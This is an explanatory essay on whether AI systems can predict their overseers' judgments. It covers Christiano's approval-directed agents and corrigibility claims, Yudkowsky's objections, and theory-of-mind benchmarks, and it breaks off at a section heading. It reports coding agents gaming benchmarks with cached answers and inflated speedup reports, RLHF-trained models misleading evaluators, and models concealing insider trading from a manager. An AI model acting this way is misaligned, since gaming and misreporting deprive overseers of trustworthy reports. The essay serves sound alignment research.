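# Can AI systems predict how their overseers would judge their actions?

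## The question and its origin

The people in charge of a capable AI system cannot watch everything it does, so a lot depends on whether the system can predict, before acting, how they would judge an action. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, care about this ability because a system that can predict an objection has the information it needs to avoid provoking one.

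Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs by itself, to speed up a slow program. The developer supplies a benchmark, which times the program on a fixed set of inputs. The agent adds code that recognises those inputs and returns stored answers, then reports that the program is "12 times faster". That is true on the benchmark, but the program is as slow as before on any other input. Could the agent have predicted how the developer would judge the code after reading it? The developer is the agent's *overseer*, the person or people whose judgment ought to guide what it does.

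The case is invented, but it closely resembles real ones. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite numerical code to run faster, and found that the agents took advantage when the benchmark's safeguards were loosened. With the inputs held fixed, code written by the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B scored a speedup of 5,309 times. The code saved its result and returned it whenever the input's memory address and a few sampled values matched the earlier ones. On fresh inputs the speedup was 20 times, so the code was faster, but most of the measured speedup came from reusing the saved result.

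*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an even closer example. One agent left the final test code alone, studied how the validator exercised the program, and then rewrote the program to fit. The researchers' audit found seven shortcut cases, with raw speedups as high as 492.8 times. They discarded one and re-evaluated the other six under a task description that forbade shortcuts, which left speedups between 1.0 and 13.1 times.

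### Training with graders

Language models first learn to predict text. Most then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces a response, something scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The *grader* is the person, program or model that does the scoring, in training or in testing. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes programs as fast and cheap but brittle, models as able to handle nuance but in need of calibration against people, and people as slow and expensive. Training uses much the same range of graders. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists rewards from human feedback, from answers that a program can verify (mostly in mathematics and coding), and from rubrics, which are written criteria that a model applies to the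 response.

The rubric version shows where human judgment enters. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y)

where cₖ is one criterion, s is the score that the response earns on it, and wₖ is its weight. Training then looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

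The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving far from a reference model, and β sets its strength. The developer's opinion enters the formula only through r, which contains only what somebody managed to write into the criteria and how the scoring model interpreted them.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Shan and Shao treat it as a kind of overfitting to one brittle rubric. In the benchmark case, the grader is the timing script, which does not penalise stored answers. Reward hacking is common on real speed-up tasks. Shetty and Jain (2025), who work on the software optimisation benchmark GSO, found that on average 30% of a model's solutions were reward hacks, and that 18% of attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests.

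Graders also sometimes fail good work. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5, handling a flight booking, found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better solution, but the model failed the test as written. So a system can predict its grader's verdicts very well and still misjudge what its overseer wants.

### Approval-directed agents

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a design in which an agent bases every decision on how its overseer would judge its actions. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent would instead choose whatever action leads to its goal.

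Hugh "just participates in a hypothetical rating process" and does not actually rate anything. This makes the scheme practical, because one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can spend far longer on each decision than the real one could. It also means that Arthur's good behavior depends entirely on his predictions, since the design contains no separate rule against lying or disabling the off switch. Arthur refrains from these things because he predicts that Hugh would rate them badly. If that prediction is wrong for some action, nothing else in the design stops him from taking it.

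The ratings also have to be sensible, and Christiano gives an example where they are not. Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off the bridge has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano suggests that Hugh either mark down risky behaviour for being risky, or penalise a wrong crossing heavily and excess caution only lightly. For example, if Hugh gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for one that ends in collapse, and 0.995 for staying off the bridge whatever its condition, then staying off has a higher expected rating than crossing (0.995 compared with 0.99).

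Christiano accepts that this approach limits performance. Arthur takes only actions that look good to both him and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits his decisions. At chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good. But Christiano expects Arthur's mistakes to be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur will be careless too, and Hugh will soon notice unless he has approved of actions that hide the problem.

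Christiano himself raises a more serious possibility. Hugh might rate some actions highly only because he misunderstands them, and an agent that maximises his approval might find and take those actions. Christiano suggests making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed as well. Arthur would then take each reasoning step because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh would be unlikely to approve of a search for errors in his own ratings.

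### The claims of 2017

The question took its present form from an argument in Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). An agent is *corrigible* if it is disposed to keep its overseers informed and able to correct it or switch it off. Christiano uses the word broadly, including helping people find out whether they built the right AI, sparing them unpleasant surprises and leaving them in effective control of their resources.

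Other theorists had argued that almost any goal-driven system would resist changes to its goals, and had looked for modifications that would remove the incentive to do so. Christiano thought that an approval-directed agent needed no such modification. It turns off when the overseer presses the off button because that is what the overseer prefers. This raises the question of what happens if the agent doesn't know the overseer's preferences or is mistaken about them. He answers in a few short paragraphs, which make several claims that different evidence would support or undermine.

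The first claim is that a rough model of the overseer is good enough. An agent does not need "particularly accurate models of a human's preferences" to predict that someone who presses the off button wants the robot to turn off, or that people do not want to hear lies. In the benchmark case, the agent needs to know only that the developer does not want a misleading number, not how much memory the developer would trade for speed or whether readable code matters more to them than fast code.

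Christiano supports this with a point about motives. If an agent is considering an action precisely because it is manipulative or would thwart the user's attempts at correction, it does not seem hard to predict that the overseer will object. The agent has already identified the objectionable feature, because that is its reason for considering the action. This reasoning fits planned deception, where a system chooses an action because it will leave someone with a false belief. It less clearly fits a coding agent that stored the answers because doing so raised the score, and never considered what the developer would believe.

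Christiano's second claim is that it is easier to read a description of a proposed course of action and answer the question "is agent X being misled?" than to devise a strategically deceptive course of action. He holds that this is an objective fact about the two problems, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, had suggested that such judgments of easiness are anthropocentric. The claim is only about relative difficulty, so the argument would hold even if both tasks were hard, as long as any system able to plan the deception could also recognise it.

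The third is that failure to predict the overseer, as Christiano writes, "becomes less likely as your agent becomes smarter, not more likely". He concludes that if near-future systems predict well enough to be corrigible, people can expect their superintelligent successors to have the same ability. He also expects a great deal of evidence to arrive long before the stakes are high.

He adds that the discussion "mostly applies on the training distribution", meaning in situations that resemble those the system was trained on, and that it sets aside how robust and reliable the predictor is. He considers adversarial training the most plausible solution to that problem. In adversarial training, people deliberately search for inputs on which the system goes wrong and train it on those. He does not think his approach is worse off than others, since any route to corrigibility that involves machine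 learning faces the same problem.

### Immediate, informed and reflective verdicts

An overseer can judge the same action differently depending on what they know and how long they think about it. The *immediate verdict* is what the overseer would say given only what they can see. For example, the developer is pleased because they see that the tests pass and read "12 times faster".

The *informed verdict* is what the overseer would say if they knew everything relevant that the system knows. Here, the developer would know about the stored answers and would object, probably to the report even more than to the code.

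The *reflective verdict*, which the overseer would reach after long thought under good conditions, is harder to predict. Cui and colleagues point out that specialising a program to a fixed workload can be sound engineering, and that distinguishing this from exploiting a benchmark requires judging each case separately. If the program will only ever run on those inputs, a developer who thinks it over might keep the stored answers but still object that the agent should have mentioned them. If the inputs will vary, the developer will still object to the stored answers after further thought.

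These differences matter because a successful deception makes the immediate verdict more favorable and the informed one less favorable. An agent that predicts immediate verdicts well has a skill that is useful for deception. The protection Christiano hopes for comes from predicting the verdict of someone who is not fooled.

In the Arbital essay, Christiano has the agent predict how Hugh would rate the action on a scale from 0 to 1 if he "understood the current situation" and had a few hours to decide. The first condition points to the informed verdict and the second to a modest version of the reflective one. Christiano deliberately limits the time to hours because someone who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced of living in a simulation, and the answer would then be a strange guide to action. The question in *Corrigibility*, "how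 happy would you be if I did a?", states neither condition. An agent could read it as a question about the immediate verdict, answer it correctly, and go ahead with the stored answers.

### From an action to a changed decision

Predicting an overseer's judgment takes several steps, and a system may be good at some and bad at others. The first step is to describe the action. The stored-answer code can fairly be described as "caches results for repeated inputs", which sounds like a respectable technique, or as "returns the benchmark's answers without computing them". Only the second description makes the objection easy to see.

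Next, the system has to predict what the overseer will believe. The developer will assume that "12 times faster" describes the program in ordinary use. The system then has to judge the gap between that belief and the truth by the overseer's standards. Most developers would object to the gap, but one who had asked the agent to look for weaknesses in the benchmark would be delighted.

Last, the system has to act on its forecast by dropping the stored answers or at least disclosing them. A correct forecast does not guarantee that it will. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, describes models that took shortcuts even though they could tell that users would not want them to.

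Christiano's claims do not cover these steps equally. The claim about rough models concerns the overseer's standards, while the comparison with planning a deception mainly concerns beliefs. The comparison also assumes the action has already been described, so it leaves open whether the system would describe its own conduct in a way that reveals what the overseer would object to. An approval-directed agent uses its prediction by design, because it selects actions by their predicted rating, but training a language model on a grader's scores does not guarantee that the model will use such a prediction.

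## Is spotting a misleading plan easier than making one?

In a single sentence of *Corrigibility*, Christiano compares judging a deception with planning one, and he offers no proof. Writing out both tasks step by step comes close to proving his claim, but only for deception that a system plans explicitly.

Let s be the true answer to some question the overseer cares about, such as how fast a program runs on new inputs. Let b(a) be the answer the overseer would believe after the agent takes action a. The action misleads the overseer if b(a) ≠ s. For the agent that stored a benchmark's answers, s is "as slow as before", and b(a) is "12 times faster" once the developer has read the report. The report was literally true of the benchmark, but the action still counts as misleading because the developer ends up with a false belief.

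An agent that plans a deception has to do something like this:

1. Think of a candidate action a.
2. Forecast b(a).
3. Check that b(a) differs from s.
4. Work out what the overseer will do because of the false belief, and how well that serves the agent's goal.
5. Repeat until some candidate is good enough.

An agent that only has to judge a proposed action does only steps 2 and 3, once each. If the planner considers 1,000 candidates and each of the first four steps takes one unit of computation, planning takes 4,000 units and judging takes 2.

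The size of that gap depends on how the planner searches. A competent liar decides what they want the other person to believe and works backwards to a story that would produce that belief, rather than trying out a thousand stories. A planner that did this and looked at only three candidates would use 12 units, which is still more than 2, but the gap is much smaller. The overlap between the tasks depends less on the search method. Even a planner with a single candidate has to forecast b(a) and see that it is false, which answers the judge's question. Otherwise it would have no reason to expect the deception to work.

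Psychologists reached the same conclusion about children before anyone applied it to language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a 1983 study by Wimmer and Perner that treated deceptive action as a sign that a child can represent other people's beliefs, because the deceiver has to plan to give the victim a false belief as a step toward the goal.

The forecast doesn't need to be very accurate either, if the agent is using it to avoid misleading people. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 plans would mislead the overseer. The agent's forecasts correctly flag 9 of them, but also wrongly flag 5% of the 990 harmless plans, or about 50, for a total of 59. An agent trying to deceive the overseer that picked one of the 59 at random would succeed about 15% of the time. An agent trying to be honest would discard all 59 and keep 941 plans, only one of which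 is misleading. So an agent can avoid most misleading plans even when its forecasts are too crude for it to deceive reliably, which supports Christiano's claim that a rough model of the overseer is enough. This assumes that the honest agent chooses among the 941 at random. If it picks the highest-scoring plan instead, it may be much more likely to choose the misleading one that its forecasts missed.

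### False beliefs that people welcome

The calculation so far addresses whether the overseer is being misled, but Christiano needs to know whether the overseer would object. An overseer could object to a plan that isn't misleading, or have no objection to one that is.

Friends who organise a surprise party give someone a false belief about Saturday evening, and the person usually thanks them for it. Poker players sit down knowing that the others will bluff. In both cases the belief is false, b(a) ≠ s, yet the informed verdict is favourable. But if an agent deleted a week of a developer's work and immediately said so, the developer would have an accurate belief about what happened and would still object strongly.

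Adding the missing standards to the calculation is difficult. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) surveys possible notions of manipulation and finds that they depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, each of which is hard to define. Comparing b(a) with s does not show whether anyone is worse off, or whether they agreed in advance to be fooled.

Desires cause a further problem because there is no true desire to check them against. A belief about a program's speed is either true or false, so there is an s to compare it with. But if an agent talks a user into wanting a bigger and more expensive project, the user may end up with no false beliefs. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* is pessimistic about this case, arguing that people think about manipulation incoherently because they rely on scientifically inaccurate intuitions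 about free will. It reviews ways to define manipulation, agency and corrigibility exactly, and guesses that no exact definition exists. If so, "objectively easy" can't be true of manipulation in general, since the system would have no objective fact to predict. It could still be true of false beliefs about checkable matters.

An agent could get by for a while on the crude rule that people object to being misled. The rule would wrongly count surprise parties as objectionable, but the agent could avoid much harm from such mistakes by asking somebody first. The rule would also miss every harm done in the open, and learning to predict objections to those harms may take a different kind of data. In his Arbital essay, Christiano points out that data about the consequences of actions is much more plentiful than data about what users approve of. Data about consequences could help an agent predict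 what an overseer will believe after reading a report, but whether the overseer will mind is a question of approval.

### Misleading without a plan

Some moths have wings that look like tree bark because birds ate the moths they noticed and the rest survived to reproduce. These moths fool birds without predicting what any bird will believe.

Reinforcement learning can produce misleading behaviour in a similar way. If the grader tends to accept confident wrong answers, the model will learn to write them. The grader, not the model, works out b(a) in this process, by reading the response and believing it. The search over candidates also takes place during training. So the finished model can mislead people without doing any of the five steps, and the argument that a planner must already be able to judge doesn't apply to it.

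In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to show this happening under ordinary training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings, train a reward model to imitate them, and then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The researchers used two tasks for which they knew the right answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

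They trained two small open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. For the questions, they used two versions of the reward model, one that imitated people's judgments of arguments about such passages and one that imitated general preferences between chatbot responses. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, human evaluators had also relied mostly on a couple of simple tests.

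People then judged the outputs on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. Training made the models' answers barely more correct, but people approved of them more often, and people accepted many more of the wrong ones:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after |
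|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they weren't putting in less effort, but the outputs had changed. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, quoted selectively from the passage, and stuck to one answer, whereas the untrained model sometimes began by defending A and ended up defending B. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators resorted to writing tests, and its wrong programs could pass all of them.

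Wen and colleagues also tested the models with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. A similar probe had earlier scored 99.3% at detecting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, where guessing would score 50%. On the newly trained models, the probe did little better than guessing. That result would be expected if the models did not represent that they were misleading anyone. But a probe can fail for many other reasons, such as being fitted to the wrong pattern, so the result is weak evidence about what the models represented.

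Later work has undermined the experiment as evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found that the experiment's code cut each story to a few hundred tokens. By their estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. So the model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. When the researchers reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

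They then repeated the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full story, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 and letting the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they kept the new model but again withheld the missing information, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the old pattern did not return. The shortened stories therefore explain much of the difference in accuracy, but the model or prompt must have mattered too.

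The critique is limited because Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. For programming, they found a milder version of the same fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems optimised for users' approval. But they doubt that the 2024 numbers show much about how often standard training has this effect.

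That doubt seems right, so the rise from 41% to 65% is not good evidence of RLHF's typical effect. But the people in the study did accept more wrong answers, and the fault in the setup is itself interesting. When a model can't do the task and its grader can't check the answer, training can only reward a convincing argument. Tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which its overseers also struggle to check, may partly share this problem.

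The shortened stories also show how judging can be harder than misleading. The model could write a fluent argument for answer B without determining whether B was right. To tell whether the argument would give a reader a false belief, it needed s, but it usually didn't have the relevant part of the story. It could perhaps have detected that it was quoting a sentence it had just made up, but the training didn't reward it for doing so.

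### Where the deceptive aim comes from

A misleading output doesn't reveal whether anything planned it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates this with a machine that flips two coins. The first determines whether it announces that it "will" or "will not" trade on insider information, and the second whether it "will" or "will not" admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. An observer who judged only by outputs would call the machine deceitful in those cases, even though the two flips are independent.

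Shkolnikov separates several questions that the word "deception" covers. The first is whether the model favoured the false answer or produced it by chance, since language models choose their words partly at random. The second is whether the model favoured that answer because it would mislead someone. The third is whether the deceptive strategy originated in the model or came from the prompt or the training data. Only the second bears directly on Christiano's comparison, because a preference that depends on whether the listener can be fooled must depend on some representation of what the listener knows.

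One of Shkolnikov's experiments tests this. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, played a trading system called Alpha that had bought shares after a tip about a secret merger. Alpha's manager, Amy, asked whether it had received non-public information before the merger was announced. In one condition Amy already knew about the tip, and in the other she knew only what Alpha reported. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the concealing answer before it chose one. When no money depended on the answer, Amy's ignorance of the tip raised the preference for concealment by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen.

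So in these models, what the listener knows does affect the choice of answer, as the argument requires. The size of the effect depends heavily on how the question is worded. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively framed ones. A follow-up that varied how the prompt described the listener's belief was inconclusive.

Another experiment tested how much of the strategy the models came up with themselves. One prompt gave Alpha a reason to conceal the tip: it told Alpha to protect its gains and warned that an honest report would reverse the trade. A second prompt also told Alpha to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. A model that follows such an instruction may not have considered what its overseer would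 believe, because whoever wrote the prompt had already worked that out.

None of this rules out models developing deceptive aims without being given them. Yudkowsky, in *User manipulation*, argues that such aims would arise by default in a sufficiently general AI. If achieving any of its goals involves its programmers or users, it has an incentive to influence them. Even a system that sincerely follows instructions would predict more success if its users gave it easier ones. Training can also contribute. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, describe a 2025 Anthropic result in which language models that learned to reward hack in the company's own training environments became more broadly misaligned.

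A system that works out how to give Amy a false belief has to forecast what she will believe, whether its aim of deceiving her came from a prompt, from training or from some other goal. The origin of that aim therefore makes no difference to the comparison between judging and planning. It does matter a great deal to whether the system would use its forecast for anything except deceiving her better.

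### Yudkowsky's objection

Christiano reports that Yudkowsky considered his judgment of what is easy "anthropocentric." The objection is presumably that people can easily see when someone is being fooled because human brains are good at reading other humans. A machine with a different design might find this hard, even if it were brilliant at strategy.

Some of Yudkowsky's arguments from the period lend some support to this view, though he aimed most of them at other parts of Christiano's programme. In a 2018 critique, he argued that imitating a mind exactly is harder than outperforming it. Building a Go program that beats the old master Shūsaku would be easier than building one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from his. People are much smarter than a pocket calculator but need pencil and paper to imitate one. By the same reasoning, a system might outwit its overseer long before it could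 predict everything the overseer would say.

Christiano agreed about exact imitation but said his approach didn't depend on it. The comparison in *Corrigibility* doesn't either. It only requires the system to predict whether the overseer would hold a particular belief, and a system that outwits the overseer by giving them that belief must already have predicted it. This part of the reasoning doesn't refer to human brains, so it would apply to a planner of any design.

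Another of Yudkowsky's examples is a stronger objection. Anyone can run a program and see that it solves Rubik's cube. Establishing that the program does nothing else is much harder, because it might also manipulate the computer's memory to broadcast phone signals. Judging looks harder than making here because the judge didn't write the program. Whoever hid the transmitter knows it is there, but an outsider has to find it among all the things the program might be doing. Christiano's response was to give the judge the maker's knowledge by using an overseer smarter than the agent, with access to the agent's inner workings, perhaps through shared parameters. He called this a hard problem. His claim about what is easy assumes "a description of a proposed course of action", and in the Rubik's cube case, most of the difficulty is in producing an honest description.

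Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether a system would keep deferring to people as it became more capable. Yudkowsky thought that corrigibility probably has a fairly simple core, but that training on human labels would be unlikely to find it because deference conflicts with capable reasoning. He compared the task to building a superintelligence that is otherwise sane but permanently believes that 51 is prime. This dispute may well be the more important one, but it concerns what a system will do with its forecasts. Someone could accept Yudkowsky's view of it and still agree with Christiano that the forecasts are easy to make.

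Christiano later proposed a measure of how easy corrigibility is that doesn't depend on human psychology. By this measure, corrigibility is easy if a model that does some task well needs only slightly more capacity to also behave corrigibly on every input. A model that plans deceptions would already be able to forecast people's beliefs, though not necessarily what they would object to. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano put the odds at about 50–50 that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can articulate in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems.

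The step-by-step argument doesn't rebut one version of the anthropocentrism complaint, because it assumes that the planner represents the overseer's *belief*. A system could instead predict only the overseer's behaviour. It might learn that reports containing a large speedup lead the developer to click "accept", and choose its reports on that basis, with no internal variable for what the developer takes to be true. The developer would be just as wrong, but the system would have skipped step 2. Humans explain each other's behaviour in terms of beliefs, but a system with other concepts might not need to. This worry is probably smaller for language models than for the systems that people imagined in 2017, because language models learn from human text, which is full of talk about who believes what. They have very likely learned the concept of belief, even if they don't use it every time they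 choose a report.

### What survives

Only a narrow version of the claim holds up. If a system knows the truth and chooses an action because it predicts that the overseer will come to believe something false, then when it makes that choice, it has what it needs to correctly judge whether the overseer is being misled. This holds regardless of how intelligent the system is or where its aim came from, and it doesn't depend on what humans find easy.

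Christiano wanted something broader, that systems capable of planning deception will also recognise misleading actions when asked about them, including actions they did not plan as deceptions. This may be true, and the example with 1,000 plans gives some reason for optimism because even rough forecasts help a lot, but the claim needs to be tested. A model might forecast beliefs well during a negotiation but badly when it reviews its own code. It might also judge each step of a long plan correctly but miss that the steps together deceive someone. Games that score models separately on deceiving and on detecting deception can test part of the claim.

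We can use this argument to decide whether the agent with the stored answers could have predicted the objection only if the agent expected the developer to misread the speedup. Otherwise, we have to test the agent.

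## Predicting what an overseer will believe and object to

To predict an overseer's verdict, a system has to predict what the overseer will believe about its action and what standards they will apply. Researchers have tested language models on these two predictions separately, mostly with questions about other people's conduct, such as a woman buying chips or someone mumbling at the movies. The results therefore show what a model can predict when its own work is not being judged.

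### What people know and what they do

*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. Psychologists often test it in children with a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box while she is away. The child must then say where Sally will look for it. A child who says "in the box" has reported where the marble is, not where Sally thinks it is. Sally's belief has to be false because, if Anne had left the marble alone, a child who had never thought about Sally's beliefs would still say "in the basket" and be right.

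Many versions of this story appear in language models' training data, so a model might answer correctly just by recognising it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used 1,147 new stories, each two sentences long and set in an everyday place such as a shop, hospital or office. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or thinks, so the model has to supply the fact that people can't see into a closed can.

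Each story comes with three questions, and each question has two possible answers:

- **Awareness:** Is Mary likely to know about the mould?
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- **Judgment:** Mary paid for the chips. Was that reasonable?

The awareness question tests *explicit* theory of mind, the ability to state what someone knows or believes when asked. The behaviour and judgment questions test *applied* theory of mind, the ability to use that knowledge to predict or judge what the person does. Other stories involve hidden flaws in second-hand goods, the contents of locked phones, and misconduct that nobody witnessed. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid on every point.

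They tested 21 models. Guessing would score 50% on each question, and the margins of error are at most about three points:

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
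| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Apart from GPT-3.5, these models nearly always recognise that Mary doesn't know about the mould. Yet they often predict that she will report it, and most of them usually call her unreasonable for paying. A score of 15% on a two-way question is too low to come from guessing, which would average 50%. The models seem to answer as if Mary knew what they have just read.

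One of GPT-4o's answers shows how this happens. In the scenario, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box towards the community garden. Prompted to think step by step, GPT-4o answered that the neighbour would put safety first, keep a distance and alert animal control. Its reasoning left out the fact that the neighbour can't see the snake.

The last four models in the table are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview did best, but GPT-5 and o1 did no better on behaviour than some models without this training. Raising o1's reasoning effort improved its score by less than two points on either question. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports similarly mixed results on theory-of-mind tasks more generally. Reasoning models mostly failed to beat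 comparable models without the training, and making o3 and o4-mini reason for longer lowered their scores. The snake example suggests that longer reasoning doesn't help much if the model never considers what the other person can see.

Newer models have the same gap, at least when they do little or no reasoning. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model run at low reasoning effort, on 297 of the stories. It scored 87.2% on awareness but 31.0% on behaviour and judgment combined. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its reasoning turned off, scored 90.2% and 55.4%. For comparison, GPT-5's two applied scores in the table average 52.2%. The studies are only roughly comparable, though, since GPT-3.5 scored 36.5% on awareness in one and 89.6% in the other, perhaps because the version or prompt differed.

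The high awareness scores are also somewhat suspect. Every story is about somebody who lacks the key fact, so the right answer to the awareness question is always "no", and a model that answered "no" every time would score 100%. The right answers to the other questions don't vary either, because the person always acts in ignorance and that is always reasonable. The tiny OpenJev-0.6B, which Chung and colleagues tested, scored 3.7% on awareness and 83.5% on behaviour and judgment. It probably leans towards answers that happen to be right, rather than understanding Mary's behaviour better than GPT-5 does.

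Gu and colleagues used only false beliefs, for the same reason that psychologists do, but adding some stories in which Mary knows about the mould would have exposed these leanings. The gap itself is harder to explain by these leanings, because answering that Mary is unaware of the mould and then predicting that she will report it is contradictory, whichever way a model leans.

### Missing ability or unused ability

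A model that fails the behaviour question may be unable to infer "Mary will pay" from "Mary doesn't know", or it may do so only when something in the prompt brings up Mary's knowledge. A missing ability would require a better model, but if the model only needs prompting, a developer might just have to ask the agent a question before it sends its report.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tried to separate the two explanations using small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of SimpleToM's awareness questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions. When the researchers repeated the behaviour questions with a reminder of the awareness question and the model's own answer to it, the score rose to 63.2%. The reminder contained no answers except the model's own, so a large part of the gap must have been ability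 that the model had but didn't use.

Gu and colleagues had earlier tried the same reminder on larger models. The first three rows below are theirs, and the last three come from Saxena and colleagues:

| Model | Behaviour | With reminder | Judgment | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5% | 82.8% | 15.3% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 58.2% | 89.5% | 10.0% | 25.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0% | 96.9% | 24.9% | 84.1% |
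| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.9% | 63.2% | 26.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.6% | 74.8% | 3.1% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.7% | 62.0% | 74.0% | 85.4% |

The reminder helped every model on both questions, but four of the six still scored below 50% on judgment. Gu and colleagues also told the models to consider the mental states of everyone involved, but this general advice did much less. GPT-4o's behaviour score fell by two points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by two. Combining the reminder with a more specific prompt for step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's average over all three questions to 97.1%, but the combined prompt directed the model to nearly everything it needed.

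Chung and colleagues tested how much of the benefit comes from seeing the awareness question and how much from having its answer. They used Jev, a model that picks from a fixed list of options and gives each a probability instead of writing text. On 200 behaviour questions from SimpleToM, Jev scored 65.0% without help, 80.5% when it saw the awareness question with no answer, and 88.5% when its own answer was added. With the opposite answer, which was usually wrong, it still scored 75.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing the question. Supplying "no" every time produced exactly the same choices as supplying Jev's own answers, so the eight-point gain from adding the answers doesn't show that Jev was using a separate inference about each person.

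Other results suggest that models lack some of the ability. Saxena and colleagues also used DynToM, a benchmark in which people's beliefs and intentions change over five scenes and many of the questions are about those changes. Even when given a table of the correct mental states in each scene, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 42.2%, Llama-3.1-8B 22.0% and GPT-oss-20B 14.5%, where guessing would score about 14%. On SimpleToM, an answered example from the same kind of story raised Llama's behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgment score from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues conclude that models can close much of the gap with help, and leave open whether they also lack some of the ability. They tested no model larger than 20 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to leading models.

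A model that sometimes mispredicts people may lack a consistent picture of how they work, rather than have one it sometimes fails to use. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) compares the actions GPT-4o predicted from people's mental states with the mental states it inferred from people's actions. If both came from one consistent picture, a mental state that GPT-4o inferred from an action should usually lead it to predict that action. The study found that the two sets of answers were unrelated. GPT-4o may have learned separate habits for separate kinds of question, in which case an overseer could infer little about its performance on other kinds from a good score on one.

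### The three questions in the benchmark case

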